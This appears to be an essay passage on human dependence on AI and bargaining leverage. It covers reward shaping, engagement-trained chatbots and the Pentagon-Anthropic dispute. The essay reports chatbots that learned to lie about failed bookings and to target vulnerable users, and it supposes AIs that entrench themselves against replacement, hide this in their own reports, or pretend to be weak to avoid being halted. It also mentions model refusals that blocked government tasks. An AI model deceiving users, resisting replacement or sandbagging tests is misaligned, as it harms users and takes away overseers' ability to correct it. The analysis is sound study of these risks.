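In the table, later points count as much as earlier ones. More generally, a program may count a point at the next step as only a fraction γ of a point now. If Φ(s) is the score of state s, the extra reward for moving from s to a new state s′ is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). When we add up these rewards over T steps, each at its value as of the first step, the scores in between cancel, leaving γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state). If γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The total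 extra reward then depends only on where the robot started, not on what it does, so the behaviour that was best before is still best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward not based on a potential can make the wrong behaviour optimal, unless the developer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known bugs to such rewards.

Potential-based rewards deal well with a mess that the robot makes and cleans up during training, but they fix only a flaw in the extra rewards, not one in the task itself. If a city rewards its AI for every repair, adding well-designed extra rewards won't remove the incentive to break things. The score also has to cover whatever the city cares about. If it counts only power cuts, an AI loses nothing by making the grid harder for engineers to understand. Training also can't penalize a repair that fails a few years later, after the training has ended.

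A reward loop is closer to what AI systems do now than a secret plan lasting decades would be. According to *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, current models usually fail in ways related to their task, such as following the letter of an instruction but not its intent, and do not generally pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal. The cleaner's loop is also a task-related failure.

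### What chatbots learned from their users

Several research teams have rewarded chatbots for keeping people talking or for winning their approval. Such rewards easily changed the chatbots' behaviour, but no chatbot in these experiments learned to create problems so that it could solve them.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports work at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot itself. They trained a second model to predict how engaging a reply would be, using signs such as whether the user kept chatting. The chatbot then wrote several possible replies, and the app sent the one predicted to be most engaging. In tests on real users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of people still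 using the app days later, by more than 30%. However, people who use an app more may just be enjoying it, so these numbers do not measure how much worse off they would be without it.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly on heart reactions. They compared three versions on real users, and each version received at least a million prompts.

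| | No reward for hearts | Moderate reward | Strong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Even in the most successful version, hearts rose only from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot started saying goodbye unnecessarily. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. An AI trained on approval may therefore learn to end conversations if doing so earns the reward.

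*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported more worrying behaviour in small language models trained on feedback from simulated users, played by other AI models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, it acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. It learned to recognise these users and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. The researchers had described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

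Safeguards did not reliably help. When Williams and colleagues had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but talked users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When the team rewarded results up to ten steps later, training became too unstable for harmful behaviour to increase much. The experiments are therefore better evidence about quick manipulation than about dependence that builds up over years, and they involved no real users.

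Flattery is the most plausible link between these habits and dependence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Flattery made people trust the AI more, which could lead them to use it more. Because flattery keeps people engaged, developers have little incentive to stop it, but OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. *Position* (2026), which argues for training AI to serve users' well-being, treats the withdrawals as evidence that optimizing for short-term approval can work against people's longer-term interests. The withdrawals also show that a developer can notice and reverse such a change.

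Chatbots may learn most of their flattery before they are trained on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The stage that trained the models to prefer some answers over others, which researchers usually blame for flattery, raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the flattery score they would have after it. Earlier stages, in which the models learned from ordinary text and example answers, seem to matter more. This does not contradict the experiments on user feedback, because the paper studied prepared comparisons between answers, not live reactions from users. But it suggests that a developer who stopped training on approval would still have a flattering chatbot.

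### An AI that wants to be shut down

People could also be in danger from depending on an AI that had no interest in power. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the main goal of being shut down. The AI works inside two software enclosures, a weak one within a strong one. Once it breaks out of the weak enclosure, it can press a button that turns it off. An AI capable enough to be dangerous should break out quickly and shut itself down before doing any harm. A less capable AI cannot reach the button, so it pursues its second goal of being useful.

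Conitzer then considers what happens if the AI fails to escape for a long time. People come to rely on it heavily, perhaps even for their survival, and then it works out how to press the button. In our city, the lights would go out, and offering the AI better terms wouldn't help because it would already have what it wanted.

The city might be able to go back to an older AI if the shutdown had not done too much damage. But if the AI escaped because of a widely publicised discovery, older AIs might be able to use the same discovery to shut themselves down. To reduce this risk, Conitzer suggests giving the AI ways out that it would find either immediately or never.

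Nobody has built a system that people depend on in this way, and the case is unusual. But a bankrupt supplier or a faulty update could leave the city just as badly off, so the city would need a good fallback even if the AI had safe goals.

### How AI differs from electricity

Most people in rich countries would be in serious trouble without electricity. Nobody planned this dependence to gain power over them, and they are far better off than people were before electricity. So perhaps dependence on AI is nothing unusual. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing tasks to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may still be able to make the important decisions, replace the AI and change the arrangement.

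Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that speeds the process up and leaving out the protests, political movements and conflicts that could slow or reverse it. In his view, even the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrived. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* similarly expects democratic governments to respond if AI causes widespread economic pain, though its author worries that wild swings between rapid adoption and harsh restrictions could themselves be destabilising.

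Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate resistance, and answer that companies profiting from AI would make this harder by using their money to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this does not make resistance unlikely. But strikes and tax refusal work only if employers need the workers and the state needs the money. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, when people may see less reason for it.

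The comparison with electricity is weakest on how much work is left to people. Electricity took over a great deal of physical work, but people still ran the power stations and decided how to use the power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier technologies automated particular tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all of those too. It could also take over inspecting, repairing and regulating the systems that people depend on. For example, an AI that drafts the city's budget can recommend getting rid of the standby crew.

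Depending on AI could be safer than depending on electricity in one respect, because a city can't easily build a second grid but may be able to buy AI from several companies. Its dependence on AI may be as manageable as its dependence on electricity if its own engineers can still judge the AI's work and another company's model can take over. But the comparison is much less reassuring if the city also relies on the AI to assess the AI's own work and whether a rival could replace it.

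## The view that the leverage belongs to the companies that own the AI

An AI system cannot sign a contract or hold a bank account, and its owner can retrain or replace it. If our city has to pay $40 million a year because it can no longer run its own grid, the money goes to the company that owns the AI. People who hold this view think dependence on AI is a real but familiar problem between powerful firms and their customers. Dorri and Zwick raise a worry of this kind about AI services that remember everything their users tell them.

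We can test the view by changing the AI and its owner separately, and in both cases the leverage goes with ownership. If the company replaced the grid AI with a newer model overnight, the city would depend on the company as much as before. If the company sold the same AI to another firm, the new owner would collect the $40 million.

The company that owns the AI may not keep all of the leverage. If only one manufacturer makes the chips the AI runs on, that manufacturer can raise its prices and take a share of what the city pays. A government can also use the law to pressure the owner.

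### Nadella's warning to firms that rely on one model

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has warned about this kind of dependence. In June 2026 he said that AI dominance could "hollow out entire industries" and compared the moment to the early years of globalization (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). In a CNN interview in July, he said that a firm without control over its AI "will not remain a firm because you've essentially outsourced your thinking" (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out*).

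By control, Nadella mostly meant control of records. Whenever employees use an outside model, they produce prompts, corrections and other data about how the firm works. He wants firms to keep these data so that they can later train their own model, starting from an open-weight model that anyone can download. He also wants them to keep the model separate from its memory and from its "harness", the software that gives it tools and instructions. A firm that did this could use several models at once and carry on with the others if one disappeared.

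This would help our city too. If it kept its own record of every setting the AI had changed and why, a rival could start from that record instead of from nothing. The city would get the same service as before, but switching would be easier.

Microsoft would profit if firms followed this advice because, as Landymore points out, it rents out the cloud computers on which businesses can run open-weight models. But it has also invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI (Сизов, 2026, *Сатья Наделла каже, що компанії віддані одному штучному інтелекту можуть не вижити*), so it makes money from closed models too. Whatever his motives, Nadella's practical advice fits the bargaining theory well. His prediction goes well beyond the theory, which implies only that firms with a poor fallback will get worse terms, and a firm can survive for a long time on bad terms. Firms that follow his advice may end up depending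 on their cloud provider instead of their model supplier.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented test of the view is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, which neither side disputes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude was also the first model to run on classified networks, an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

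Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

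Pentagon officials thought a supplier should not set limits on lawful military operations. One told Axios that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The same official admitted that the Pentagon would need "an orderly replacement" if it cut ties.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security. Or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government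 compel companies to supply it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on them. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that he wrote that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, was still emailing Amodei about a draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove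 Anthropic's products.

The armed forces could not stop using Claude immediately. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that they went on using it in the war in Iran after the order. Claude was part of Maven, a Palantir system that suggests and ranks targets. According to McNamee, sources told The Washington Post that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin the change in Iran operations.

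By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him saying that the Maven work had moved months earlier.

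Meanwhile Anthropic had sued, and because Hegseth had used two different laws, two courts heard the case. The California court blocked the government's actions on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused on 8 April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the court as not wanting to make the government "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor". Together the decisions kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let other agencies keep using Claude, as MeriTalk explained.

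The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August the California judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but not that it had any real reason to expect sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, replied that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, and his organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the Pentagon's position.

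On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term he considered essential, and that he was entitled to do so. The judges also noted that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. They took seriously the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, a phrase quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

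On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon does not have to buy Claude again.

### How much it cost to leave

Some parts of the government could stop using Claude far more easily than others. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models about a week after the order. The health department told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not yet know where it relied on Claude. The military took more than six months to make the change.

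The difference seems to be how much other software people had built around the model. An office worker who loses one chatbot can open another, but Maven's operators were in the middle of a war and needed a replacement that worked with classified data and Palantir's software. Contractors' trade associations told the court that some contractors would have to redesign products that contained Claude's work.

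It is less clear how much quality the Pentagon lost. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the case against Anthropic and had a motive to say so. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's own platform, which did not allow AI agents or connect to email, so Claude would probably have been much slower there too.

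### Why dependence did not secure the terms

Anthropic's position gave it some leverage. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had accepted the company's two restrictions while granting it a top-secret clearance. The Pentagon later gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's AI instead of doing so at once, and it kept negotiating after announcing the break. But this was not enough for Anthropic to keep both its restrictions and the contract.

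Much of this is due to rival models. Suppose our city is planning for the next five years. Its current AI is worth $100 million a year to it. A rival's AI would be worth $95 million a year but would take six months to install, and without any AI the city would get only $20 million a year. If the current supplier switched off its system immediately, the city would get $10 million in the first six months and $427.5 million over the rest of the five years, for a total of $437.5 million. That is $62.5 million less than the $500 million it would get by staying, and this difference is its dependence on the current supplier. The table shows dependence in other cases, calculated the same way and leaving out prices.

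| | Old AI stops at once | Old AI runs for six more months |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 400 | 360 |
| A rival worth 95 | 62.5 | 22.5 |

The rival removes more than four fifths of the city's dependence, and keeping the old AI during the switch removes nearly two thirds of the rest. Under Nash's bargaining solution, the supplier could then claim only 11.25 over five years, compared with 200 if it had no rival and could stop the service at once.

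The Pentagon was in roughly the bottom right-hand position. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not, and the government did not rebut it. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what users typed. It could withhold later models, but the one inside Maven would keep working until the Pentagon replaced it. A supplier that ran its AI on its own computers would have much more leverage.

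The Pentagon could also threaten Anthropic with losses far larger than the contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while the contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Nash's 1953 theory covers threats of this kind, but ordinary customers can't make them. A city in a dispute with its grid supplier could cancel the contract and perhaps sue, but it could not tell thousands of other companies to stop dealing with it.

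Even so, Anthropic did not give in. If it had cared only about money, it should have accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Nash's theory would not easily explain why a deal worth so much to both sides collapsed. Amodei gave moral and technical reasons for refusing, while Hegseth and Trump treated the restrictions as a question of who commands the armed forces. It is hard to compromise when both sides see the disputed point as a matter of principle.

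Whether Anthropic was using leverage at all is open to dispute. Trump accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon, and Hegseth said its real aim was a veto over military operations. Its offer to help the Pentagon leave suggests otherwise, because it made Anthropic's terms easier to refuse. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the restrictions were a problem for the Pentagon, which had built an important system around a product whose terms it could not change. The dependence looks unplanned. Michael said that being "solely reliant on one model" would have been a mistake for the Pentagon even without a dispute, because the leading model changes so often.

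The government also remained interested in Anthropic. In April 2026, while the lawsuits continued, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model for finding and fixing security flaws, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. The California judge saw this as a sign that officials did not fear sabotage. The government's continued interest also suggests that a supplier can regain some leverage with each new model that its rivals have not yet matched.

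The case suggests that a buyer with good alternatives can stop using even a deeply embedded AI within about half a year. It is weak evidence about buyers with less money and no power to punish a supplier, and about misaligned AI. Anthropic acted openly, putting its restrictions in writing and arguing for them in public, so the Pentagon knew what it was refusing. If Maven had contained a hidden fault, the Pentagon would have had nothing to negotiate about. Claude took no part in the talks, and the dispute did not depend on what Claude wanted, if it wanted anything.

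### How leverage could pass from the owner to the AI

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with its partners to fix it. Because the company could override its model's refusals, any leverage they created belonged to the company. An AI would start to gain leverage of its own if its owner could no longer override it.

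One reason might be that the owner depends on the AI too. If the grid company would lose its $40 million contract by withdrawing its model, it would tolerate up to $40 million a year of trouble from the model before withdrawing it. The model could benefit from this without having any legal rights. In *AI 2027*, the company still owns Agent-4 when its oversight committee votes to keep using it, but the company has already lost much of its freedom to replace the model.

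An owner that depends on a model too much to withdraw it may still be able to retrain it, provided the owner can see what is wrong. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before approving it for use, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Such tests are good at finding a model that refuses to do its job, but they are much less likely to find one that does its job well and chooses, between two equally good repairs, the one that only it can maintain. The California judge noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which also means that the Pentagon could not fully inspect the replacements.

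The owner might also let the AI negotiate and maintain systems on its behalf. Suppose the grid AI handles the renewal of the city's contract. The company could get $40 million a year, but the AI accepts $30 million in exchange for the city's promise not to change the model for ten years. The company sees a signed contract and a satisfied customer, and may never learn that it gave up $10 million a year to keep its own AI in place. If the AI also writes the maintenance reports, the company would need another source of information to find out.

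None of these conditions is enough alone. An owner that depends on its AI can still correct it if it can inspect it properly, and even an owner that can't inspect its AI can replace it if it has a good substitute. An AI that negotiates badly for its owner isn't very dangerous if someone else reads the contracts. The AI would also need its own goals that lasted across versions, which people who hold the owner-leverage view doubt it would have. If it had no such goals, an owner that lost control of it would have an unreliable product, and the leverage might pass to a rival or to nobody.

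In October 2026, Nadella proposed seven rules for running AI inside companies and advised companies to "trust the model the least", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. One rule calls for an emergency brake, so that an authorised person can always stop a model in the middle of a task. This would help an owner that discovered its AI was making deals for itself. But if the grid company had no other model ready to run the city's grid, using the brake would cause a blackout and probably end the contract, so its managers would have a strong reason to leave the AI running.

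## Whether mutual need protects people

The city's grid AI needs people too. It runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people repair, and a long blackout would probably shut it down. If both sides would lose heavily by ending their cooperation, each has a reason to keep the other satisfied. This is the most hopeful of the main views about dependence on AI, because mutual need could protect people even from an AI that didn't care about them.

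Erik Brynjolfsson, in a passage Mohseni quotes, writes that people whose work AI complements "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making". Kulveit and his co-authors, however, expect AI to end institutions' need for people. The hope that mutual need will protect people therefore depends on what they could still offer an AI that did every job better than they did.

### What people could still sell

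The economics writer Noah Smith thinks such an AI might leave most people with well-paid work. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the idea that hiring someone slower than you can make sense if your own time is worth more elsewhere. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour, losing $500 in fees. An accountant takes an hour but charges $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers because it had something far more valuable to do with its computing power.

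Unlike the lawyer, an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. If it is short of chips, people are worth hiring, because they don't need advanced chips. If it is short of energy, hiring people is a waste, since they use energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do best to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Smith notes a similar exception: if energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to make more AI might be profitable.

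Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that wages will cover living costs. If a worker saves the AI $5 worth of computing a day, the AI will pay at most $5 a day, even if the worker needs more to live on. Mohseni points out that people must add more value than they need to receive, which is a much stronger condition than adding some value.

### Trading instead of fighting

Even if people have something to sell, an AI might prefer to take it by force. Suppose a misaligned AI is about as capable as people, so either side could win a fight. Its owner can delete or retrain it at any time and has a good reason to do so, because an AI that shares 80% of the owner's goals is worth more to the owner than one that shares 40%. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein describe this situation with made-up payoffs, counting deletion and retraining as attacks by people.

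| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then sell a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could punish whichever side cheated. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while attacking could gain a side 5,000 but would end trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have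 gained by attacking.

This works only if both sides care enough about later trades. Salib and Goldstein leave that out of their calculation and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades, which is too optimistic. In their example, if each trade counts for 99.9% as much as the one before it, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, which is less than a surprise attack. For trade to be worth more, each trade has to count for more than 99.94% as much as the previous one. Two sides that traded thousands of times a day might easily meet this condition, but two that made one large deal a year would not.

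Trade must also have no known end. If the AI expects to need nothing from people after 2040, it has no reason to refrain from attacking at the last trade before then. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to attack earlier. Even in the best case, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help by signaling that people intended to cooperate.

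Some evidence suggests that trade keeps the peace between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trading. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But these groups could all expect to have something to sell each other in future, and it is uncertain whether people and AI systems will.

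Salib and Goldstein would give AIs some rights but withhold the rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities, because an AI could use these to become too powerful to need trade. They also want the law to forbid AIs from investing in weapons or political influence. They accept that their proposal would not protect people from an AI that can already defeat them while losing almost nothing.

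### An AI that no longer needs people

People might be safe even once their work no longer matters, Barnett (2024) argues in the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post in which he supports the rights proposal. AIs could then harm people more easily, but would have less reason to. He compares people to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in anyone else's way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, other people might have a reason to fight them, but since they don't, there is little to gain from it.

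Hunter-gatherers have often lost their land, though. Barnett also considers a comparison with wild animals, which people kill in large numbers by clearing forests, without meaning to harm them. He doubts that AIs would treat people this way. One reason they might not is that an advanced AI could leave Earth, as Potapov (2026) argues in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*. Mars has most of the raw materials industry needs, and machines don't need air. While the AI still relied on factories on Earth, a war would cut off its supplies, so it would do better to cooperate. As it built its own industry elsewhere, people would become less able to shut it down, and it would have less reason to fight them over Earth.

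Potapov expects this to take decades or perhaps a century, and acknowledges that neither side could easily convince the other that it would keep cooperating. His argument also shows that mutual need could be temporary, because the AI cooperates while it needs people and uses that cooperation to stop needing them. People are then safe only if it leaves Earth's land and energy alone, and it would have a strong reason to use them because Earth is close by and its power stations are already built.

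Economists often argue that rational enemies can find a deal that is better for both than fighting. One of Barnett's critics in the same discussion argues that if an AI could start a pandemic, the deal might be that people paid it not to, and it or another AI could soon ask for more. As people grew weaker, AIs might eventually offer them a painless death in return for not resisting, and even this would count as better for both sides than a war. Barnett replies that AIs would probably create so much wealth that people could still have a comfortable retirement, though he admits that he has not fully defended this.

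### Peace on bad terms

Barnett and his critic are really arguing about the terms of peace. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. But suppose the AI has a 90% chance of winning. It would then expect 72% from a war and people would expect 8%, so both sides should accept a deal that leaves people with 10%.

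Whether 10% is a disaster depends on what people can do with it. If AI has made resources far more productive, people might live better on 10% than they do now. Mohseni's model is useful because it compares the peaceful deal with the pre-AI baseline instead of with war.

In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. If people get a share x, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are when people use them. Each additional resource helps people less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so the baseline payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people can reach that payoff with a share of only 0.1.

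| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ (theta) | The AI's independence: the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people |
| γ (gamma) | The cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output |
| δ (delta) | The cost to people if bargaining fails, as a fraction of their pre-AI payoff |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, including advantages such as patience and speed |

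Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all, and people can't hurt it, so γ is 0. If θ is 0.7, the AI would lose 30% of its output without people, so it will give up at most 30% of the resources to keep them working. More generally, the most it will give up is a share of 1 − θ. People need a share of 0.1 to match the baseline, so trade alone can protect them only while θ is below 0.9. Making the AI more capable doesn't change this limit if θ stays the same, because its output increases in the same proportion with and without people.

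If people can also hurt the AI, the most it will give up rises to 1 − θ + γ, where γ is the share of its output that conflict would destroy. At a θ of 0.95, the AI would give people at most 0.05 for their help alone. If conflict would destroy another 8% of its output, it would give them up to 0.13, which is enough. But the AI would then be better off without people, so the two sides no longer need each other. The threat also weakens as the AI grows. If people can destroy 8 units of output, γ is 0.08 for an AI that produces 100 units but only 0.008 for one that produces 1,000.

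These limits are what the AI could accept, but people may well get less. Suppose θ is 0.5 and people need a share of 0.02 to keep working for the AI. Mohseni uses a version of Nash's solution in which p determines how far the deal favours the AI. The table gives people's payoff, which must exceed 0.632 for them to be better off than before AI.

| AI's bargaining power | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
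|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 (equal) | 0.900 | 0.837 | 0.789 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.738 | 0.535 | 0.377 |
| p close to 1 | 0.632 | 0.316 | 0.181 |

With equal bargaining power, people gain from AI even when they would lose 90% of what they had before if bargaining failed. When the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, they get only their fallback, which is half their old payoff if δ is 0.5. The AI still depends on them for half its output throughout the table. The fall stops at 0.181 because the AI has to leave people the 0.02 that keeps them working.

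Mutual need can stop protecting people long before it disappears. Mohseni considers a hypothetical path on which the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together and AI makes resources three times as productive. Trade could in principle protect people until θ reaches two thirds, but it stops doing so when θ is only about a third, because by then the AI is too strong a bargainer.

### What engineered dependence would gain the AI

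We can extend Mohseni's model to engineered dependence, which Mohseni does not discuss, by treating it as a way to raise δ. In the grid example, the city's fallback fell from its pre-AI baseline of 80 to 20. The city would lose three quarters of its old position if the supplier left, so δ would be 0.75. A supplier that got the standby crew disbanded would raise δ without changing how much it needed the city.

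This extension also gives a rough idea of whether the scheme would be worthwhile for the AI. With p close to 1, raising δ from 0 to 0.5 halves people's payoff, from 0.632 to 0.316. But the AI's share of resources rises only from 0.90 to about 0.96, because people already needed only a small share. If the AI would lose everything when caught, the scheme would be worthwhile only if the chance of that was below about 6%. If AI made resources only three times as productive, people would need a larger share and the AI could gain more by reducing it, so it could accept a risk of up to about 24%.

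An AI might therefore have little reason to engineer dependence in a very rich world, even though people would suffer badly if it did. This is reassuring about a cautious AI, but less so about unplanned dependence, which can raise δ just as much without anyone taking a risk.

### Promises, hidden abilities and chokepoints

People could try to agree on good terms early, while the AI still needs them, but an AI whose power is growing may not keep its promises once it is stronger. Mohseni models this with two periods. People make a deal with the AI in the first, then decide whether to let it become more capable and independent. If they expect worse terms later, they halt its development, even when continuing could have made both sides better off. A binding promise about the later terms would solve the problem, but someone would have to be able to enforce it against a much stronger AI.

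Making the AI care somewhat more about people does not necessarily help. Mohseni measures this care, or alignment, from 0 to 1. In one worked example, people sometimes halt progress that could have benefited both them and the AI. They do so in 65% of the cases considered when alignment is 0, and in 86% when it is 0.8. An AI that cares more gives people a better deal at the start, so they have more to lose if progress continues. These halts disappear only when alignment passes about 0.995.

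People also need to know when to halt an AI. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, because they couldn't tell whether it was safe. A capable AI then does better by pretending to be weak, as long as it loses less than (1 − η) × V by pretending, where V is the value to the AI of continuing and η is the chance that tests expose the pretence. If continuing is worth 100 and tests catch 30% of pretenders, the AI will pretend whenever it loses less than 70 by doing so.

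A well-meaning AI would also pretend to be weak, since it too wants to continue. So in this model a test result is weak evidence of how capable an AI is, and catching an AI pretending does not show that it is misaligned. The result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, because otherwise people would not trust an AI that appeared weak. The result is a good argument against a rule that stops every capable AI regardless of what else people know about it.

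Even an AI that badly needs people may not have to pay them much. If any of several identical groups can supply what it needs, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. For example, if ten cities could host the AI's data centre and each would be desperate without the contract, the AI could offer all of them terms barely better than having no contract. People have leverage only if the AI can't go elsewhere or if all the suppliers act together.

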